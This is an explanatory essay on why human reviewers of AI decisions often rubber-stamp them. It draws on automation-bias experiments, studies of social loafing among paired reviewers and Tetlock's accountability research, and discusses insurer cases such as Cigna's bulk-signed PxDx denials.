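# Designing accountability so that human reviewers of AI decisions actually scrutinize them

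## What it means to check an AI decision

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system proposes a decision and a person must approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. Hospitals, courts and employers use versions of this process, and lawmakers often require it where a mistake could do serious harm. The idea is that machines make errors and a person who looks at each case will catch some of them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on whether people do and reports mixed results. Some operators spot a system's errors, some let them through, and some overrule a system that was right.

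Making people answer for their reviews may not improve those reviews. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how having to justify a judgement changes it, and they have not found that it reliably helps. Philip Tetlock, who did much of this work, told Government Executive (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people think more self-critically. It helps to define checking precisely before asking which forms could work on someone who reviews an AI system.

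### A benefits claim

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman whose employer has cut her hours applies for help with her rent. An AI system processes her form, payslips and bank statements, compares her income with the legal limit, and recommends that a caseworker refuse the application because her income is too high. The caseworker can approve, change or reject the recommendation, and can open the same documents with one click. The system has counted a single back payment as monthly income, a mistake that anyone who opens the bank statement can see.

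The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who must approve the decision. Scrutiny means checking the AI output against independent evidence, so that the reviewer's response depends on whether the output is right. The bank statement is independent evidence, but the system's own summary ("monthly income above limit") is not, because it contains the same mistake as the decision. A caseworker could read the summary carefully and still not find the mistake.

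Rubber-stamping means approving outputs whether or not they are right. Axios' *In AI we trust* (2019) used the word for what happens when an "overworked or overly trusting person" follows algorithmic advice without question. A caseworker who reads every summary and tidies the wording of the letter is still rubber-stamping if they approve wrong refusals as readily as right ones. An override is a decision to change or reject the AI output, and it can be as thoughtless as an approval.

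Automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of rubber-stamping. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation when better evidence was available, as when the caseworker approves the refusal although the bank statement contradicts it. If the system passes a claim without a warning and the caseworker therefore misses two different dates of birth in the file, that is an omission error.

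In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias from strong. A caseworker with weak automation bias never opens the bank statement. One with strong automation bias opens it, sees the back payment, and approves the refusal anyway, assuming the system must know better. They liken the weak form to negligence and call the strong form deference. Making people look at the evidence would help with the weak form but might do nothing for the strong one.

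Their definition of automation bias also excludes errors that occur because a reviewer's workload makes checking impossible. A caseworker with a minute per file will rubber-stamp decisions whether or not they trust the machine. Sterz and colleagues list what a person needs to oversee a system effectively: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the intention to do the job. Accountability most directly affects the intention. It may also make people concentrate harder, but it cannot give a caseworker access to records they lack, such as a bank statement.

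### Why accuracy and override rates mislead

Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Each decision is a yes or a no, so a reviewer who overturns one either corrects an error or creates one. Here are the results four different reviewers would produce from the same 1,000 decisions.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong decisions caught (of 50) | Sound decisions overturned (of 950) | Final accuracy |
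|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Checks | 49 | 30 | 19 | 96.1% |
| Overturns at random | 49 | about 2.5 | about 46.5 | about 90.6% |
| Checks, but overrules too readily | 60 | 30 | 30 | 95.0% |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, 4.9%, although one read the files and the other's overrides were no better than random. A manager who saw only the number of overrides could not tell the two reviewers apart.

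Final accuracy is no better a measure. The first and fourth reviewers both end at 95%, but the first changed nothing, while the fourth corrected wrong decisions for 30 people and introduced wrong decisions for 30 others. Even the good reviewer in the second row raises accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, because the system was already right so often. Ordinary month-to-month variation in the claims can easily hide a difference that small.

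We can distinguish these reviewers by comparing how often each overrides the system when it is wrong with how often each does so when it is right. The second reviewer overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the sound ones. For the random reviewer both rates are 4.9%, and for the one who always agrees both are zero. The gap between the two rates indicates scrutiny. A caseworker who rejected everything would catch every error, but the gap would be zero because both rates would be 100%. Calculating the gap requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and an office that already knew this would have little need for the reviewer.

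Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with telling a signal from noise, makes the same distinction between skill and the threshold for acting. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, apply it to intelligence analysts looking for signs that a country is building nuclear weapons. Two analysts can be equally good at telling the guilty from the innocent and still give different answers, because one raises the alarm on weaker evidence. Pressure from above can move the threshold without changing skill. In the benefits office, a caseworker who fears blame for approving a bad refusal may start overturning more refusals, both correct and incorrect. The override rate then rises, and the office may wrongly conclude that its staff have become more vigilant.

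A reviewer who opens every bank statement, redoes every sum, and agrees with the system every time because it was right every time leaves the same record of decisions as one who approves everything without checking. With an error rate of 5% and twenty unrelated files a day, about 36% of days will contain no errors. Scrutiny depends partly on what the reviewer would have done had the output been wrong, and correct outputs can't reveal that. Testing this requires wrong outputs, either ones that occur naturally or seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. A minimum override quota would penalise careful reviewers when the system is accurate and teach them to overturn sound decisions.

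### People watching an imperfect machine

A laboratory study from the 1990s shows how much overall performance and checking can differ. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simulated flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and displayed the action to take. Skitka told this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty information and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they knew which to believe when the two conflicted.

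Each session contained 100 events, and on six of them the aid displayed nothing. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group therefore noticed about 59% of them and the unaided group 97%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which does not fit the reported mean.) On six other events the aid displayed a wrong instruction, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

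The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they got 83.03 right, against 71.85. Someone judging by the total would correctly conclude that the aid was worth having, but would not learn that its users got fewer than six right on the twelve events where it failed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to report the same experiment. According to its abstract, the unaided group outperformed the aided one on monitoring, which fits the events where the aid failed but not the total.

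The students relied on the machine even though they thought it was less accurate than it was. It correctly announced 94% of events, and they guessed about 81%. This is a reason to doubt that a warning label ("this system can make mistakes") will get people to check.

Skitka also asked the aided students afterwards whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.66). Their answers account statistically for a little under half of the variation between students in commission errors. Students who believed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy also made more errors of both kinds (.44 and .59). Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (−.44), although Skitka reverses this relationship in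 the text.

These correlations do not show that handing over responsibility caused the errors. They come from 39 people who filled in a questionnaire after the task, so a student who had made little effort may have been reporting that honestly. They are still the study's most suggestive evidence about accountability, because an employer can try to give responsibility back to reviewers.

This evidence is old and comes from an artificial setting. The software ran on a 486 PC, the participants were earning course credit, and the aid announced button presses. But professionals have made the same kind of mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots who used it complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made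 the same error. They also cite Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who found that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, regardless of experience.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, still treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. The summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes the concern as a tendency to trust AI results "without sufficient scrutiny and despite contradictions". According to Computer Weekly, the international report also cites one study in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI help three months after the help was introduced. If this effect holds more widely, it would weaken human review as a safeguard, because reviewers who are losing the ability to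 interpret independent evidence can make little use of it.

### What accountability adds

Skitka's procedure did not require the students to explain their button presses to anyone. Later experimenters added such a requirement, making their participants accountable. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, give the standard definition of accountability as the expectation, spoken or unspoken, that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to others. It usually comes with consequences, which Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, describe as ranging from scornful stares to the loss of one's livelihood or even life.

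Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, stress that accountability depends on expectation, so no evaluation has to take place as long as the person believes that one might. A clause in a staff handbook that no caseworker remembers therefore creates no accountability in this sense. In the laboratory, a sentence or two can create it. Schori-Eyal and colleagues told some of their 73 Israeli students that another researcher would interview them about their reasons, and told the rest that their answers were anonymous. All of them then read eight short, mostly ambiguous accounts of possible attacks and decided whether to shoot the suspect. The students who expected an interview chose to shoot less often. But the researchers counted shooting as a mistake in seven of the eight scenarios, so the result shows that these students had a higher threshold for shooting, but can't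 show that they were better at telling real attackers from innocent people.

"Hold them accountable" is an incomplete instruction. Tetlock and Mellers break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. For people reviewing AI decisions, five questions cover most of what an organisation can vary: who answers, to whom, for what, when they learn that they will have to answer, and with what consequences.

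In the benefits office, the caseworker usually has to answer for a decision, because the caseworker's name is on it. The manager who set the quota of files, or whoever bought the system, could also be held accountable. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) treats it as a defect when the public can demand answers only from the end user and not from others whose responsibilities are equally important.

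The audience is the person or body the reviewer answers to, such as a supervisor, an auditor, a court or perhaps the claimant. It matters a good deal whether the reviewer knows in advance what the audience would like to hear, and it also matters what the audience asks about. A supervisor can ask how the reviewer reached the decision or whether it turned out to be correct. In a busy office, the supervisor may ask only how many files the reviewer closed, in which case the reviewer is accountable only for that number.

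A caseworker who knows before opening a file that someone may ask about it can still read it differently. Researchers call this pre-decisional accountability. If the caseworker first learns this when the claimant complains, they have already made the decision and can only defend it.

Definitions of accountability disagree about consequences. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes a synthesis by the political scientist Lindberg and notes that it is unsettled whether the audience may punish someone for a bad explanation or only for failing to give one. If only a missing explanation can be punished, a caseworker can fully satisfy the duty by typing "reviewed, agree with recommendation" into a text box for every case. If a bad explanation can also be punished, somebody has to read what the caseworker typed and decide whether the reason is any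 good.

Responsibility and liability are often used to mean accountability, but neither guarantees that anyone will check. Responsibility consists of duties, which *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes as obligations that people define in advance. A caseworker can have a duty to check claims, and feel it strongly, without ever having to explain themselves to another person. Hall and colleagues distinguish accountability from responsibility by its external audience. Liability concerns who must pay or face a legal penalty. The benefits office may have to repay a wrongly refused claimant even if nobody questioned the caseworker.

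Transparency means making information available. The office could be fully transparent by publishing a log of every approval and override, but accountability needs someone who reads the log, asks about it and can act on the answer. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as an explanation, followed by questions and judgement, then possible consequences. A published log only supplies material for the explanation.

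The explanation can also fail because the person giving it does not know the reasons for the decision. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* gives the example of a public servant who uses software to rank job applicants without knowing why it ranks them that way. Even if someone summons the official, asks questions and threatens sanctions, the official can truthfully explain very little beyond having accepted the ranking.

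## How a human signature can spread blame

The simplest way to make someone answer for a decision is to put their name on it. The argument for doing this with AI decisions is that a person who has to sign off on each one will expect blame if it turns out to be wrong, and so will check it first.

Each premise can be false. In the benefits office, a caseworker may sign a refusal along with forty others in a single click, so nobody has approved that refusal individually. The caseworker may not expect blame, because few claimants complain and the system recommended the refusal. Even a caseworker who expects blame may have only a minute per file, or may open the bank statement and miss the back payment.

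The premise about blame is the weakest, because a signature does not remove the other parties who could take responsibility. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when sharing a task makes each party feel less responsible. A reviewer shares the task with the AI system and often with other reviewers.

### Leaving it to the machine

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, proposed that a computer can act as a moral buffer, distancing people from the consequences of their actions so that they feel less responsible. The article is mainly about weapons. Someone who redirects a missile from 1,000 miles away sees a screen, not the people the missile will hit. Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's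 account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when they could not. A caseworker who sees a claim number and the words "monthly income above limit" is similarly distant from the woman who needs help with her rent.

Milgram varied the distance to the victim, though, and no computer recommended the shocks. Cummings thought people probably treat a computer as another member of the group and assign it part of their responsibility, but presented this as a question for research.

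MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes experiments with scenarios from courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which the outcome suggested that a decision-maker was racially biased. Participants held that person less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. Advice from a human had about the same effect.

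The experiments suggest that a reviewer who follows the system can reasonably expect less blame. If an appeal panel thinks the way these participants did, a caseworker who followed the system has a partial excuse. The experiments do not show that decision-makers feel less responsible, because the participants were judging someone else.

It is harder to establish that people who hand responsibility to an AI then check less. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The researchers had tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation of which features of the car had driven the AI's answer.

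People who held the AI more responsible for the results more often gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one (a correlation of .32). They also more often accepted the AI's help when it was right, but this link was weaker (.19) and not statistically significant after controlling for trust and how transparent the AI seemed. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can backfire, because an AI that shows its reasoning seems more like the decision-maker.

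Their data support this only weakly. Seeing explanations correlated at only about .10 with both holding the AI responsible and following its wrong advice. The strong correlations are among people's impressions of the AI, such as how transparent and how competent it seemed. Participants also answered the responsibility questions after the task, and one question equated responsibility with contribution. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer four times could truthfully say it had contributed a lot. Skitka's correlation between off-loading responsibility and making errors has the same weakness.

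In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) controlled the cause better by varying what people could do and then asking how responsible they felt. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to judge.

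Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. This suggests that a system can remove most of an overseer's options without reducing their sense of responsibility, as long as it leaves a real choice. Participants with one action also made the most accurate decisions, as expected, since the only action available to them was the correct one. Having two options instead of six did not significantly improve accuracy.

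Even the one-action group could reject the AI's suggestion, but across the whole experiment participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. Rejecting did nothing to save the drone, and Faas and colleagues describe it as a pseudo-choice. An approval screen can have the same flaw. A reject button gives a caseworker little choice if rejecting a refusal means retyping the whole claim by hand while trying to meet a quota.

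The experiment measured participants' feelings, not whether they checked the AI's advice, and the AI was so reliable in the first nine rounds that accepting its advice was sensible. It is also unclear whether participants with one action assigned the responsibility they didn't feel to anyone or anything else. They did not hold the developer any more responsible, and the article is inconsistent about whether their view of the AI's responsibility changed.

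### Adding a second reviewer

An office worried about rubber-stamping might ask for two signatures. In theory, if each reviewer independently catches 70% of errors, only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) get past both.

In another of the studies for NASA, Skitka tested the effect of adding a second person. 48 students did the simulated flight task alone and 96 did it in pairs, all with the imperfect monitoring aid. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map and also did multiplication problems. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs and people working alone did not differ significantly.

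The same experiment tested two simple remedies. Skitka told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they had to. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" on screen with every instruction. Neither the stricter order nor the prompt had a significant effect on either kind of error.

Training about the errors themselves reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A third group learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to prevent them. These crews followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.31 for crews told that they must verify and 3.84 for crews told that they could.

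Skitka spread 96 crews over twelve combinations of crew size, training and prompt, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The arithmetic may also have distracted the co-pilot from helping. Still, the results are discouraging for offices that rely on a line such as "I have reviewed this recommendation" above the signature. Unless someone follows it up, a caseworker can ignore that instruction to verify as easily as the students ignored theirs.

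A second person may not help because each partner puts in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured this effort directly while 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated process diagnosed problems and proposed actions. Participants had to click on two readings to check a diagnosis. Some worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same process and that only the team's result would count.

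People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked an average of 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone, although with so few participants a real gain could have gone undetected. The partnered participants knew that they were not solely responsible, but they rated their motivation and sense of liability about as highly as people working alone did. An employer could not have detected the missing checks by asking staff whether they took the job seriously.

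The automation never failed in that experiment, so there were no errors to catch. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that did include failures. People who worked with a partner, and expected evaluation only as a team, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. How much a loss of that size matters depends on how good one person is to begin with:

| One reviewer alone catches | Two reviewers who stay equally careful catch | Two reviewers who each catch a quarter fewer catch |
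|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 77% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

At around 89%, the second reviewer adds nothing, and above that the pair does worse than one careful person. In Cymek's experiments, two partners together did no better than one person alone. The table also overstates how well the pair does, because it assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent. For example, two caseworkers who both read the system's summary and skip the bank statement will miss the same back payment.

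Cymek gave another group of partnered participants the same partner and task, but told them they would get feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked about as much, and found about as many failures, as people working alone, and their teams did better than single workers. This suggests that a second signature can help if each reviewer expects to hear what they personally caught and missed, an expectation that requiring two signatures does not create.

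*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), a later study by the same researcher, had mixed results. Participants searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms, either alone or in pairs, with one person inspecting after the other. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first inspector's marks. When the marks were visible, they spent significantly less time on each image, but they found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both versions.

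Cymek also describes an earlier quality-control study in which the second person checked far less and found fewer defects when they could see a highly reliable partner's ratings. The effect did not appear when the ratings were hidden. Reviewers of AI decisions are usually in the worse position, since they see the answer of a fast and mostly accurate system before they start.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except for a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long. In one condition, students worked alone. In the other, they received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected, with red marks around the defects. Every defect was marked in the first 240 images,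 but five in the last 80 were not.

Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board, took about the same time and reported feeling responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept up the physical routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

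The evidence is thin. The gap is about one defect per person, and the test statistic (Z = −1.83) is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. The students working alone had also spent three blocks finding defects, while the robot's partners had found none that it had missed, so lack of practice could explain part of the difference. But if the result holds, it undermines the premise that people who feel answerable will check usefully. It is also a problem for offices that monitor reviewers by logging which documents they open and for how long, because the two groups looked the same on those measures.

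### Blame without control

Sometimes the blame falls on a signer who could not have prevented the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

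Cummings gives an example of how little control an operator can have. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training in a very complex system. Formally, a human could have stopped each launch, but blaming the operators for not doing so would ignore most of the reasons they didn't.

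A reviewer in a crumple zone is a scapegoat, while one who can avoid blame by pointing to the machine has cover, as a judge may have after following an official recommendation. The error goes uncorrected in both cases, but only cover benefits the reviewer. The two problems also need different remedies, and the reason is easiest to see by asking when a caseworker who cared only about avoiding blame would benefit from checking.

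Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that checking would catch, and *b* the chance that a missed error leads to blame. If being blamed costs the caseworker *B*, and checking a file costs *c* in time and effort, checking pays only when

*w* × *d* × *b* × *B* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong, checking catches 60% of those, and one in twenty wrongly refused claimants complains. Then checking saves the caseworker from blame in about one file in 670. At five minutes a file, that is more than 55 hours of checking for each complaint avoided. Many caseworkers would check anyway because they care about the claimants, but having to sign gives them little extra reason to.

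Cover reduces *b* or *B*, because the audience either never hears of the error or accepts "the system recommended it" as an excuse. A scapegoat may face a large *B*, but *d* is close to zero, because a reviewer who has only ten seconds or lacks a key document cannot find the error. Harsher penalties cannot make a scapegoat check; only more time, better records or real power to change the decision could. Penalties might make a covered reviewer check, but only if errors come to light and the audience stops accepting the excuse.

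### Doctors who signed in bulk

In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PxDx to compare each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's illness was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

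According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them told the reporters.

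Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. A Cigna doctor signed off on refusing to pay, on the grounds that the test was not medically necessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor signed off on upholding the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier diagnosis of the deficiency the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

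Every premise of the argument for sign-off looks weak in Cigna's case. A named doctor signed each letter, but doctors signed them in batches. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so doctors had little reason to expect to hear about their mistakes. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which made them answerable for volume. A former official who helped conceive the program said the legal department had approved it, which gave the doctors further cover. They were more exposed to blame outside the company. Van Terheyden first suspected the doctor whose name was on his letter, although that doctor had not designed the system.

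Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that describing it as a way to reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes a later company statement that only "a small subset" of services go through PxDx. Cigna (2025) also denies in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm". By ProPublica's description, PxDx is closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI system, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who signs off a machine's recommendations.

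Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims but let others continue, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to act in plan members' interests. According to Courthouse News, Drozd wrote that reading the plan to require only that a medical director "pushes the button" "conflicts with the plain language of the plan". He was deciding whether the patients had made an adequate legal case, not whether their account of the facts was true.

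Three of the patients could not pursue their claims over PxDx because the judge accepted Cigna's argument that they lacked standing to claim it had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a general difficulty in such lawsuits, since insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled the claim and patients struggle to prove otherwise. A doctor's signature makes an algorithm's role even harder to prove, because the denial letter looks the same whether the doctor spent an hour or a second on the file.

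By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the patients file their request to sue as a class on 29 October. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is about whether clinicians made the coverage decisions at all. Families of two deceased patients sued in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off care after hospital stays for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for people on the federal health programme for older Americans. Speaking for the company, an Optum spokesperson told Becker's that the tool does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). According to *AI in insurance coverage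 decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), the families say that UnitedHealth's own plan documents promised decisions by clinicians, so the case depends partly on whether the company kept that promise.

A judge allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed in February 2025. In September the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to how it had decided the named patients' claims. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents, granting the families' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's case page for *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In August 2026 the two sides were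 still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows.

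## Whom the reviewer answers to: audiences with known and unknown views

Cigna's doctors had an audience in the company itself, which sent them a monthly count of the cases they had cleared and so left little doubt about what it wanted. They might have worked differently if they had expected questions about individual patients from someone whose opinion they could not guess. Philip Tetlock's research from the 1980s suggests that people who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, while people who don't know tend to look harder for flaws in their own reasoning.

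### Three ways to cope with an audience

Tetlock's social contingency model describes how people respond when they expect to have to justify a judgement. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* says the model rests mainly on two motives, which are to win the audience's approval and to save mental effort. How people pursue both depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already committed to a position.

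Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office knows that their supervisor thinks most claimants exaggerate their need. The caseworker leans towards refusing the claim because refusal will win the supervisor's approval and takes little thought. Tetlock called this shortcut the acceptability heuristic.

A caseworker who doesn't know the supervisor's view cannot take the shortcut of adopting it. The best preparation is to imagine what a critic might ask ("Is that large deposit really her monthly pay?") and find the answer before deciding. Tetlock called this response pre-emptive self-criticism, and it is the one most likely to make the caseworker open the bank statement.

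The caseworker may instead learn only after approving the refusal that someone will ask questions about it. Changing their mind now would look weak or incompetent, so they concentrate on finding reasons why the refusal was right. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering. They might still open the bank statement, but they would be looking for evidence that supports the refusal.

### What Tetlock's participants wrote

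Tetlock published two of the experiments behind the model in 1983. In one, participants took positions on controversial social issues and privately wrote down their thoughts. According to Sluga, participants who knew their audience's views moved their stated positions towards those views, while those who did not know wrote more complex thoughts.

In the other experiment, participants judged a criminal case after seeing the evidence for and against the defendant in different orders. People who did not expect to justify their judgement gave too much weight to whatever they saw first (a primacy effect). The effect disappeared when people knew before seeing any evidence that they would have to explain themselves. Learning this only after seeing the evidence did not help, presumably because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier evidence.

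An AI recommendation is often the first thing a reviewer sees, so it might carry extra weight in the same way. If it does, the caseworker needs to know before seeing the recommendation that questions will follow. This is an extrapolation, though, because Tetlock's participants saw evidence, not someone else's conclusion about it.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three strategies in one experiment. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They promised some participants complete anonymity and told the others to expect a recorded conversation in which they would justify their opinions to another participant. Some of those expecting a conversation learned nothing about the other participant's politics,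 while others learned that he or she was consistently liberal or conservative.

Participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on the issues, before or after they rated each policy. Scorers then graded the complexity of what they wrote from 1 to 7, and nobody scored 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. One who felt torn between punishing terrible crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how such considerations fit together.

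| Whom participants expected to answer to | Average complexity when they wrote before taking a position | Average complexity when they wrote after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote first, only those with an unknown audience thought in clearly more complex ways. Those who knew the audience's politics shifted their opinions toward the audience's. On a seven-point scale where higher ratings were more liberal, participants averaged 5.5 when they expected to talk to a liberal, 4.4 when they expected a conservative, and 4.8 when they expected nobody. People with an unknown audience averaged 4.7, so they had not simply moved to the middle of the scale to avoid an argument.

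Among people who took a position before writing down their thoughts, those who expected to justify it wrote simpler thoughts. Commitment alone did not have this effect, since people who answered to no one wrote equally complex thoughts whether they took a position before or after writing. An employer that demands reasons after the decision may therefore get worse thinking than one that demands none.

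All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but those who rated the policies before writing still became defensive once they had committed themselves. A caseworker who clicks "approve" and then types a reason may be in a similar position, even if they knew the form would ask for one. The experiment recorded only what these participants wrote after rating the policies, so it can't show how carefully they thought before choosing their ratings.

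There is some evidence of the same defensiveness in business decisions. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 simulation by Fox and Staw in which people put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. However, Sluga notes that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate the finding that accountability deepens commitment to a failing course of action.

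One 1989 result did not fit the model. Participants shifted towards the audience's view only if they had written down their thoughts first. If conformity were an effort-saving reflex, it should have appeared whether or not they wrote their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants had really tried to see the issues as the other person would. A caseworker might likewise spend ten minutes on a file working out how to agree with their boss.

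It is also unclear how much the extra complexity helps. The gain was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and even the highest average was close to 2. More importantly, a researcher can't mark someone's position on capital punishment as right or wrong. A reviewer who sees many sides of a claim could still approve a wrong refusal.

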